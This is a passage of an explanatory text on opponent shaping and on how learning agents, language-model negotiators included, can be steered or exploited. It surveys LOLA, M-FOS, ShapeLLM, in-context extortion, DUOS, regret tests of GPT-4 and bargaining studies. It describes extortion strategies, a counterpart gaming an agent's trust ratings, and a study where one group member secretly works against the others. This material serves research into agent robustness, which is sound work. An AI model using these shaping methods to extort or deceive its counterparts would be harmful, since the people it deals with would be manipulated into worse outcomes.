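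Policy regret alone does not protect a learner from an optimizer. The optimizer's plan in the Top/Bottom game does not depend on the learner's moves, so allowing the opponent to react does not change the comparison with constant actions, and the exploited learner still has no regret. The newer definition can also compare the learner with a strategy that plays Left for 500 rounds and then Mid, which would have earned 550 points instead of 0. But an optimizer facing a learner that switched so promptly would have chosen a different plan. Policy regret holds the optimizer's strategy fixed when the learner changes its own, whereas Pareto-domination lets the optimizer choose a new plan for each algorithm.

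## Shaping agents that learn by reinforcement or in context

The learners in the previous sections follow rules simple enough to analyse by hand. Many AI agents instead learn by *reinforcement*. They act, receive rewards and adjust the parameters of a *policy*, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. In one simple case this process is exactly Hedge, so the optimizer can use the same plans. For neural networks, the evidence comes mostly from experiments in which one agent learns to steer another's learning.

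### When a policy gradient is Hedge

Suppose an agent has a score $\theta_b$ for each action $b$ and plays $b$ with probability

$$\pi(b) = \frac{e^{\theta_b}}{\sum_c e^{\theta_c}} .$$

This formula is the *softmax*. A *policy gradient* method changes each score in proportion to its effect on the expected payoff $\bar u$, which for a softmax is $\pi(b)\,[u(b) - \bar u]$. The score of an action that did better than average therefore rises, but only slowly if the agent rarely plays it.

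The *natural* policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. For a table of softmax scores, this correction cancels the factor $\pi(b)$, so each score rises by $\eta\,[u(b) - \bar u]$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Subtracting the same $\bar u$ from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the update is

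$$\pi_{t+1}(b) = \frac{\pi_t(b)\, e^{\eta\, u_t(b)}}{Z_t},$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that starts with equal probabilities therefore plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta U_b}$, where $U_b$ is the action's total payoff so far. With payoffs of 0 or 1 and $\eta = \ln 2$, an action's weight doubles each time it pays, as in the worked example of Hedge. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that the two updates are identical. Since Hedge is mean-based, so is this agent, and playing Top and then Bottom works against it.

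This holds when the agent faces the same situation in every round and learns what each action would have earned. An agent that faces several situations needs a separate row of scores for each. Its update replaces $u_t(b)$ with the long-run value of choosing $b$ in that situation and following the current policy afterwards, as in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026). These values depend on the agent's own policy as well as the opponent's, so theorems about a fixed payoff table don't apply directly.

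### Where the match breaks down

Without the natural-gradient correction, the update keeps the factor $\pi(b)$, so the score of an action that the agent plays 1% of the time changes a hundred times more slowly than under Hedge.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) showed how slowly a policy gradient learner can adapt when its opponent switches actions. The game was matching pennies, where the learner wins a point if the two coins match and loses one if they differ, with a third action added that always forfeits the round. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the game and tails for the rest. The plain policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the length of the game, even with the learning rate tuned for each length, while Hedge's regret stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched, the policy gradient learner hardly ever played tails, so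 its score for tails rose too slowly.

A mean-based learner would have almost no regret in this game. Heads has the higher total payoff until 80% of the way through, when the learner has broken even. The learner then switches to tails and wins the remaining rounds, so it earns as much as it would have by playing tails throughout. The plain policy gradient is therefore not mean-based in this game, and an optimizer cannot predict its moves from payoff totals alone.

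A second difference arises when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took and, like EXP3, divides that payoff by the action's probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) showed that this division cancels the factor $\pi(b)$ in the plain policy gradient. In the version closer to Hedge, the division does not cancel, so a rare action can cause a very large update, and learning is noisier.

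A neural network uses the same parameters to produce scores for every situation, so an update meant for one situation also changes the scores in others. Common training methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) also limit how far a single update can move the policy. The proofs for Hedge do not cover a network trained this way, and such a network may be neither mean-based nor no-regret.

### LOLA: differentiating through the opponent's learning step

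Research on *opponent shaping* developed largely apart from the theory of regret. An influential early method was LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' parameters, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be their expected long-run payoffs. A *naive learner* treats the other agent as fixed and moves its own parameters in whatever direction raises its payoff. A LOLA agent expects its opponent to take such a step,

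$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2),$$

and tries to maximize $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its own payoff after that step. For small steps, this gives the update

$$\theta^1 \;\leftarrow\; \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two agents' learning rates. A naive learner's update stops after the second term. The last term comes from differentiating through the opponent's learning step. It combines how a change in $\theta^1$ would redirect the opponent's next update with how much the first agent would gain from that change of direction.

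Suppose an employer offers a bonus of $x$ and a worker supplies effort $y$. The employer earns $y - x^2/2$ and the worker earns $xy - y^2/2$. A naive employer treats effort as fixed, so it cuts the bonus to 0. The worker's effort then falls to 0, and both earn nothing. For a LOLA employer, the last term adds $\eta$ to the naive gradient of $-x$, because each extra unit of bonus raises the worker's next step by $\eta$ and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer. The bonus settles at $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$, effort also reaches 0.5 and the employer earns 0.375. The employer would earn 0.5 if it committed to a bonus of 1, but LOLA accounts for only the worker's next step.

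Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other.

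LOLA has several weaknesses. It needs to know the opponent's payoffs and parameters, though it can estimate the parameters from behaviour. It also relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when the agent has to estimate them from play. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. LOLA also treats every opponent as naive. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. Looking further ahead doesn't solve this. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that two LOLA agents with many look-ahead steps did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each tried to extort the other.

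### Shaping over many updates

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) replaces LOLA's formula with trial and error. Its method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. At each move in the long game, the shaper chooses a policy for the next episode of the ordinary game, and the opponent updates its parameters between episodes. The shaper's reward is its total payoff over all the episodes, of which there were 100 in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. This is the same control problem the optimizer faces, but the shaper learns a plan from experience instead of calculating one, and it doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule.

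Against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS discovered *extortion*, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. An extorter can respond to the other player's moves so that their long-run averages always satisfy

$$x - 1 = 3\,(y - 1),$$

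where $x$ is the extorter's average and $y$ the other player's. The other player can raise its own average above 1 only by giving the extorter three times as large a gain. It does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.8 and the extorter 3.4. A learner that follows its own payoff therefore learns to cooperate on bad terms.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents against each other by first pairing them with naive learners, then gradually replacing these with other M-FOS agents. Trained this way, the agents learned to cooperate. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the method to a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes. Language models lack such a memory, so later work put the necessary information in the prompt.

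### One language model shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) did this with a method called ShapeLLM. The shaper and the naive learner were both copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In each round, each model received a description of the game and the previous round's moves, and replied with a single token that stood for an action. The naive learner updated its parameters with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximize its total reward over all of them. Its prompt also included a running count of each outcome across the five episodes, to give it information about the effects of the opponent's updates.

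After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round over five training runs with different random seeds, or ten runs for two naive learners in Chicken and Stag Hunt. The last column gives the highest average payoff a shaper could get if the learner always chose a best response to the shaper's strategy.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its opponent | Shaper's limit |
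|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3.67 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |

In Chicken, the shaper learned to drive straight, and the opponent's best response was to swerve. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, for a payoff of 1 each. The shaper hunted stag, and its opponent learned to do the same, for a payoff of nearly 4 each. A shaper could get both results by committing to one action, and a learner with low swap regret would respond the same way.

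The other two results exceed the limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the extortion example, a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round. If the learner gets at least that much, the shaper can get at most 3.67. The shaper earned more because its opponent kept cooperating while earning almost nothing. This is worse for the opponent than extortion, where cooperating earns it more than defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

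### What the loss in matching pennies shows

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so the constant-sum bound implies that no optimizer can keep winning it against a no-regret learner. Losing 0.99 per round is almost the worst possible result, whereas tossing a coin guarantees an average of zero.

The 0.99 comes from games played after training, whereas regret concerns the rounds in which a learner is still adapting. A no-regret learner can have a bad policy when training stops. But this learner also did badly during training. Play converged to both coins showing heads about half the time and both showing tails the other half, and the shaper won either way. Always playing heads against those same moves would have broken even, so the learner's regret in this phase was close to 1 per round. It therefore lacked even the basic guarantee that Hedge provides, and its loss is no evidence about whether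 a learner also needs low swap regret.

Some of the training settings may have contributed. At the usual learning rate, naive learners in matching pennies settled on predictable strategies even against each other, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth. The shaper's learning rate was then more than twice its opponent's. PPO also penalized the learner for departing from the original model's outputs, which can slow its response to losses.

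The shaper's additional information alone does not explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, it still averaged 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 0 in matching pennies. Shaping also worked against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

It was more sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt laid out the payoffs as a table, the averages in the Prisoner's Dilemma were 3.50 and 0.53. When it listed the actions in reverse order, both models started out cooperating almost every time, and some runs kept cooperating until the researchers added an exploration bonus. They also tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games, because results under the default settings varied widely between runs. All the experiments used one small model, two actions and no conversation.

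Shaping can also help the opponent if the shaper has an incentive to do so. In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the opponent's payoffs unchanged. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, and the opponent averaged 2.86 instead of the 1 it would have earned without shaping.

### Extorting an agent that adapts within an episode

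An agent can be shaped without updating its parameters. Language models and other sequence models can adapt their behaviour to what has happened so far in an episode, which is called *in-context learning*. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied this with small recurrent networks playing a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1.

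They built up the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent against randomly chosen fixed strategies, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating. The agent learned to work out which kind of opponent it faced and switch to a best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, using its tendency to adapt to push it into cooperating on unequal terms.
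3. They let two extorters train against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within episodes and then through parameter updates, until both cooperated.

The third result is surprising because two players with fixed extortion strategies would each get only 1, the payoff for mutual defection. If each enforced the rule $x - 1 = 3(y - 1)$, with $x$ as their own average payoff and $y$ as the other player's, both rules could hold only when each averaged 1. But the best response to an extorter is to cooperate more, so agents that keep adapting move away from mutual defection.

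Weis and colleagues then combined the stages in a single training process. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which it faced. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods, with results averaged over ten seeds. One was a standard policy gradient method. The other trained a network to predict the whole course of play, then multiplied its predicted probability for each action by $e^{\beta \hat Q}$, where $\hat Q$ is the action's estimated value. This reweighting has the same form as the natural policy gradient update.

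Two further experiments tested whether adaptation within the episode caused the cooperation. In one, the agents were told who their opponent was at the start of each episode, so they didn't need to infer it from play. In the other, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so the agents had little reason to learn to adapt. Both changes led to mutual defection. Cooperation thus depended on the same adaptability that made the agents open to extortion.

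The last step is the least reliable. With the standard policy gradient method, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to defection, depending on the random seed. The failure of LOLA agents with many look-ahead steps also shows that two would-be extorters do not always end up cooperating. Weis and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to large models, which already learn in context, but they tested only small networks in one game.

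### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues train language models to reciprocate more directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in two games about dividing items. To counter this, they adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. A standard policy gradient weights the update for each action by its *advantage*, meaning how much better the result was than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces the first agent's advantage in round $t$, $A^1_t$, with

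$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k .$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage, $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. If the first agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the other agent, whereas if the first agent has done worse, training reinforces actions that hurt it. The formula needs no second derivatives, so it is practical for large models.

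Models trained this way learned to cooperate while punishing greedy opponents. After training, Piche and colleagues fixed one such agent's parameters and let a naive learner train against it. The learner failed to exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation, so a fixed strategy was enough to steer it. During training, however, the method requires access to the other agents' advantages, which is easy to get when one developer trains every agent but not when an opponent belongs to a competitor.

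### Discovering a rule for shaping

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a more recent method that learns the update rule itself. After each match of 20 rounds, a network takes in the agent's own record of play and payoff table, and outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. Lee and colleagues trained this network to maximize the agent's payoff over its whole lifetime, mostly against copies of itself and naive learners. Once deployed, the network has no access to the opponent's policy, parameters or payoffs.

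In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, a DUOS agent and a naive learner each started out cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. Over all 50 matches, the naive learner's payoff averaged 0.90 and the DUOS agent's averaged 3.96. Unlike the ShapeLLM scores, these averages include the period when the naive learner was still learning.

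Lee and colleagues then checked whether the DUOS agent's final policy could have achieved this by itself. When the agent played that policy unchanged from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The sequence of policies therefore mattered, much as the order of Top and Bottom matters to the optimizer. However, this test compares DUOS with only one fixed policy, and proving the learner manipulable would require comparing it with the best fixed policy.

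Naive learners also lost in matching pennies, by 0.19 per round against DUOS and 0.47 against M-FOS. These averages cover only 50 updates, too few for a no-regret guarantee to limit losses much. If each match counts as one round, the bound for Hedge with two actions still allows an average regret of 0.47 after 50 updates.

DUOS agents cooperated with copies of themselves in 93.4% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shapers that had trained only against naive learners did much worse against each other. In Chicken, M-FOS averaged 0.06 per round and its opponent, the recurrent-network shaper, averaged 0.26, because both kept driving straight and crashing. Two players who took turns swerving would have averaged 2.5 each.

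To make DUOS harder to exploit, Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new opponents to profit from the current rule and added them to its training. In matching pennies, this cut their measure of exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. They also tried to include Advantage Alignment in their comparison, but none of their six runs reproduced its original result for small networks in the Prisoner's Dilemma. No code was available for the original experiment.

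DUOS learned a separate rule for each game, though the rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma also worked fairly well in Chicken and Stag Hunt. It did not learn to shape opponents in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins. In that game, the network could only rescale an ordinary policy gradient step, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged.

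## AI agents that bargain repeatedly with each other

Language models can already haggle over prices, contracts and shares of resources for people and firms. A counterpart that deals with the same agent many times could try to steer what the agent learns, as the optimizer does in the Top/Bottom game. The exploitation theorems apply to such an agent only under certain conditions:

- The same parties deal with each other many times.
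- Something carries over between deals, either a memory or an update to the model's weights.
- The agent has at least three options, or private information that varies between deals.
- The two sides' interests are not wholly opposed.
- The counterpart can predict how the agent will adapt.

### Which of the conditions hold

Firms often negotiate with the same suppliers repeatedly. A language model on its own retains nothing from one negotiation to the next, but developers now give agents persistent records. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiations, an agent keeps profiles of its counterparts and written guidance on strategy, while the underlying model stays the same. If a partner fails to deliver, the agent can lower that partner's reliability rating and turn to others. In an example from *EvolveMAS* (2026), a buyer's memory includes a rule about meeting halfway, and it provides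 a suggested counteroffer of $44 when the seller asks for $58.60. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies groups whose members carry trust from one negotiation to the next while one of them secretly works against the rest.

A counterpart could build up such ratings and then exploit them. A partner that reliably delivers many small orders might keep a good rating even after one costly failure, much as the exploiting seller gives goods away before it raises the price.

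Most negotiations give an agent far more than three options, since a price alone can take many values. An agent that can only accept or refuse has only two options, and low ordinary regret protects it unless the deal's value to it varies and only the agent sees that value.

It is less clear whether the agents' interests are sufficiently aligned. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a negotiation where an item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can pay up to 63. Any deal in this range divides 20 points between them, and the points are lost only if the negotiation fails. If we simplify this so that the buyer makes one whole-dollar offer each time and the seller never accepts less than 62, a no-regret buyer learns to offer 62, because it then earns 1 and lower offers earn nothing.

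The seller gets 19 of the 20 points with this fixed strategy, so planning against the buyer's algorithm could add at most 1 more, and low swap regret would hardly help the buyer. When agents bargain over a single known surplus, a stubborn counterpart is therefore a greater danger than a manipulative one. Changing strategy gains the seller more when the buyer's budget varies and the seller cannot see it, as in the scheme with free goods.

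Language models may be easier to predict than people. If an agent runs on a public model, its counterpart can run the same model as a simulator, like the one Handina and colleagues give their optimizer. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memory, which are usually private. Without a simulator, the counterpart has to infer the agent's goals from its responses. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that this is slow against a mean-based learner.

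### How many deals a guarantee needs

With three options and payoffs between 0 and 1, the Hedge bound on average regret is about 0.21 per deal after 100 deals and 0.02 after 10,000. The table also gives the bound for Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm and includes a case with 21 options, one for each whole-dollar price from $43 to $63.

| Deals | Regret, 3 options | Regret, 21 options | Swap regret, 3 options | Swap regret, 21 options |
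|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.81 | above 1 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.36 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Payoffs differ by at most 1, so a bound on average regret is uninformative if it is above 1. Two firms that sign one contract a week need almost two years to reach 100 deals and 192 years to reach 10,000. A bidder that enters one auction a minute reaches 10,000 within a week. The bounds describe the worst case, and actual regret may be much lower, but they guarantee little in a short relationship.

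A short relationship also limits what an optimizer can gain from a slow learner. If the Top/Bottom game lasts only 100 rounds, Hedge with a learning rate set for that length adapts so little that the optimizer's two-phase plan loses about 20 points. The same plan gains 90 points against Follow the Leader. If an agent changes its behaviour after a few deals, a counterpart could therefore exploit it long before any regret guarantee becomes useful.

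### Regret in language-model agents

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models of that period. In each round, the prompt listed every option's loss in all earlier rounds, and the model chose the probability of playing each option in the next round. The prompt included an instruction to use the history, but no explanation of how to use it and no request for low regret. When losses were random or followed a trend, regret mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms. Results were similar in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.

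In long games, though, GPT-4o's average regret fell slowly. In runs of 500 rounds with uniformly random costs, where the prompt gave only each option's total so far, its total regret grew roughly as $t^{0.85}$, compared with $t^{0.6}$ for a Follow-the-Regularized-Leader algorithm. Average regret falls whenever the exponent is below 1, but making a game ten times as long reduces it by only about 30% at 0.85, compared with 60% at 0.6.

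GPT-4 did badly on two harder sequences of losses. In one, the better of two options alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. In the other, an adversary looked at the model's probabilities, then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier option and zero to the other. In both cases, Park and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to the length of the game. A counterpart with directly opposed interests that could predict the agent's next move would behave like this adversary.

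Some evidence suggests that these models were roughly mean-based. The models tended to randomize and to refer to sums or averages of past payoffs in their explanations. Park and colleagues also proved that, under particular assumptions about the training data, a model trained to predict good decisions from noisy records would play Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. They call this explanation hypothetical because the developers had not published how they trained the models.

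But GPT-4 could also spot patterns that don't show up in payoff totals. When the better option alternated without noise, it recognized the alternation and predicted the next round. In another sequence, the alternation stopped partway and one option stayed better from then on. GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms on that sequence when it saw every round, but did much worse than them when it saw only totals.

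Park and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, directly to have low regret. They proved that with a single attention layer, this training can produce a Follow-the-Regularized-Leader algorithm. Such algorithms are mean-based, so training for low regret can create a learner that an optimizer can exploit. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) applies the same idea to low swap regret, which would protect the learner.

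A later paper, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), reports tests in which Gemma 2 27B chose among options with unknown payoffs. The model reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it picked the best option it had already tried instead of the optimal one. Reinforcement learning lowered regret in two smaller versions of the model. Greedy habits may make an agent easier to steer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues classify as mean-based the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, which plays the option with the best average except in occasional random trials.

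*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 on choosing among four experts over 100 rounds. The model had lower regret when prompted to keep notes.

Two other studies suggest that payoff totals are not enough to predict what an agent will do. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fitted update rules to agents' moves and written reasoning. The rules depended on how many rounds remained and how far opponents had departed from cooperative play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models agents as forecasters that learn to predict their opponents' strategies and best-respond to them. If the forecasts become accurate, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. However, an optimizer would try to keep the forecasts wrong, and the agents in the experiments played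 against copies of themselves, not an optimizer.

### The same model with different histories

Some of these differences may come from the prompts. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. One of the three routes was always cheapest for each driver, whatever the others did. (If all 18 took it, each paid 360. Without that route they would have split evenly between the other two and paid 300.)

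Only the record of earlier rounds shown to agents varied. They saw either the full chat or a summary, and either everyone's choices or only their own. They also saw either their payoff in each round or their "regret", here meaning how much more the best route would have earned in that round. The table gives the average number of agents on the cheapest route.

| | Payoffs, everyone's choices | Payoffs, own choices | Regrets, everyone's choices | Regrets, own choices |
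|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full chat** | 4.74 | 8.25 | 9.90 | 17.52 |
| **Summary** | 10.88 | 15.90 | 17.36 | 17.71 |

Hedge averaged 13.87 in the same game, and people in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.82. GPT-4o therefore did much worse than Hedge with some records and better with others. Goodyear and colleagues informally observed that agents with the full chat often reasoned only from the previous round.

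This game shows that the designer of an agent's memory partly determines how the agent learns. A memory that keeps only totals pushes the agent towards mean-based play. An agent with a full record can detect that a counterpart has changed its strategy, but may then give too much weight to the latest round. The game can't show whether an agent can be manipulated, because a learner that has found the best route has no reason to leave it.

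### Simulating the other side

An agent may not adapt just because it has past deals to learn from. Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate over an item for 20 episodes, with prompts that asked them to learn from earlier results. They tried 49 pairings of bargaining styles, such as "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational". In most pairings, the first agent earned about as much in the last five episodes as in the first five.

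Their own method improves on this without updating any weights. Before each message:

1. A second model reads the past negotiations, summarizes how the opponent behaves and takes the opponent's part.
2. The agent thinks of several strategies, usually five, and drafts a message for each.
3. It plays each message out against the simulated opponent until the negotiation ends, then sends the one that earned the most.

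Liu and colleagues also tested an exchange game. One side starts with 25 units of good A, which it values at 0.5 each, and 5 units of good B, which it values at 2.5 each. The other side's holdings and values are reversed. If each side trades all 25 units of the good it values less, each gains 50. The table shows how much the method added to three models' results against Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over ten runs.

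| Model | As buyer | As seller | Exchange, moving first | Exchange, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +30.7 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 | +10.0 | +18.5 | +9.0 | +29.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | +4.8 | +14.7 | +13.3 | +6.1 |

The published table has no units. The buyer and seller figures are probably percentages of the surplus, because a gain of $18.50 would be nearly the whole $20 surplus. The method had the highest average in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though some of its leads were well within the margin of error. Letting the models think for longer helped less and sometimes made results worse. With four candidate messages, simulation made Gemini use about 11 times as many tokens as without the method, and with ten candidates about 29 times as many, for almost no further gain.

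The method imitates *smooth fictitious play*. A player using this rule assumes that the opponent will mix its actions in the proportions seen so far. It works out each of its own actions' average payoff against that mixture, adds random noise and picks the highest. In a game with a payoff table, multiplying the averages by the number of past rounds turns them into totals, so in round $t$ the player picks

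$$b_t = \arg\max_b \big[\, U_b + (t-1)\,\eta_t\,\epsilon_b \,\big],$$

where $U_b$ is the total that action $b$ would have earned so far, $\epsilon_b$ is random noise and $\eta_t$ sets its strength. This is Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. If $\eta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the rule is therefore mean-based as well as no-regret, and an optimizer could exploit it in the Top/Bottom game.

The proof doesn't extend to the language-model version. Its simulated opponent works from the text of past negotiations instead of exact frequencies, and is prompted to assume the best outcome for the agent when unsure. The agent compares only a few messages, and Liu and colleagues add no noise because sampling already makes its choices vary. They do prove that the simulation's estimate of a strategy's payoff is off by at most the sum of its errors in predicting each of the opponent's replies.

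The method is still designed to copy the opponent's average past behaviour, as if the opponent never changed. If a seller made concessions for ten deals and then stood firm, the buyer would probably still expect concessions, and the method's built-in optimism could prolong the mistake. Liu and colleagues tested several adaptive opponents, including one that used the same method, but none designed to mislead the agent over many deals. The method would also make a poor optimizer, because it ranks messages by their payoff in the current negotiation, so an agent using it would never accept a worse deal now to get better ones later.

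### Losing to a stronger model

An agent can do badly in negotiations even if no one exploits how it learns. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in December 2025 in which Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Each agent could spend $100, and nobody intervened once trading began. In the version whose trades the employees carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

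In two parallel versions of the market, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus. For the same item, sellers with Opus agents received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The participants did not notice the disadvantage. They rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

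This gap came from the strength of the models and is not evidence of manipulation. It appears in comparisons of single sales, and Anthropic did not test whether agents learned from one deal to the next. A test of manipulation would pair the same two agents many times, let one plan against the other's learning, and compare the planning agent's earnings with what it would earn from the best fixed strategy.

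Other studies find that more skilled agents do much better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models in simulated supply chains realized more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to sell to several buyers at once. The model earned 4.7 times the average reward of GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, which tended to settle for mediocre deals.

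### Misreporting to one's own agent

A learning agent's own user can also steer the learning in a market, and may only have to give the agent a false number at the start. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows this with two firms that sell the same product. Each firm's no-regret agent chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. Production costs 1/2 per unit, but each agent knows only the cost its user reports. In the long run, the agents reach the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs.

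| Reported costs | Firm 1 produces | Firm 2 produces | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (true) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4, which is more than its true cost would justify. Firm 2's agent learns to produce less, and firm 1 gains more from this cut than it loses by overproducing. Firm 1 would also choose to produce 1/4 if it could commit to a quantity in advance, so the false report earns it exactly its Stackelberg value. But firm 2 has the same incentive to misreport. If both report 2/5, neither gains from changing its report, and both earn less than if both had reported truthfully. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

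Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan give a game in which one user has an action that is best whatever the other does, and earns 2 if both report truthfully. That user can raise their payoff to nearly 3.5 by exaggerating the value of a different outcome to their agent. If the other user then misreports as well, the two earn about 3 and 4, more than either earned when both were truthful. In a variant of matching pennies, the first user can raise their payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 if only they misreport, but when both users choose their best reports, they earn the same as if both had been truthful.

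In a companion study of auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users gain by misreporting their values to their agents in second-price auctions, even though a person bidding directly does best by bidding the true value. In first-price auctions, where direct bidders bid below their true values, users preferred to report their values to their agents truthfully.

These results describe how no-regret agents play after many rounds. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation of the matching-pennies variant, the frequencies of play were within about half a percentage point of the prediction after 50,000 rounds. A user whose agent makes only a few dozen deals cannot count on the other agent adapting this way.

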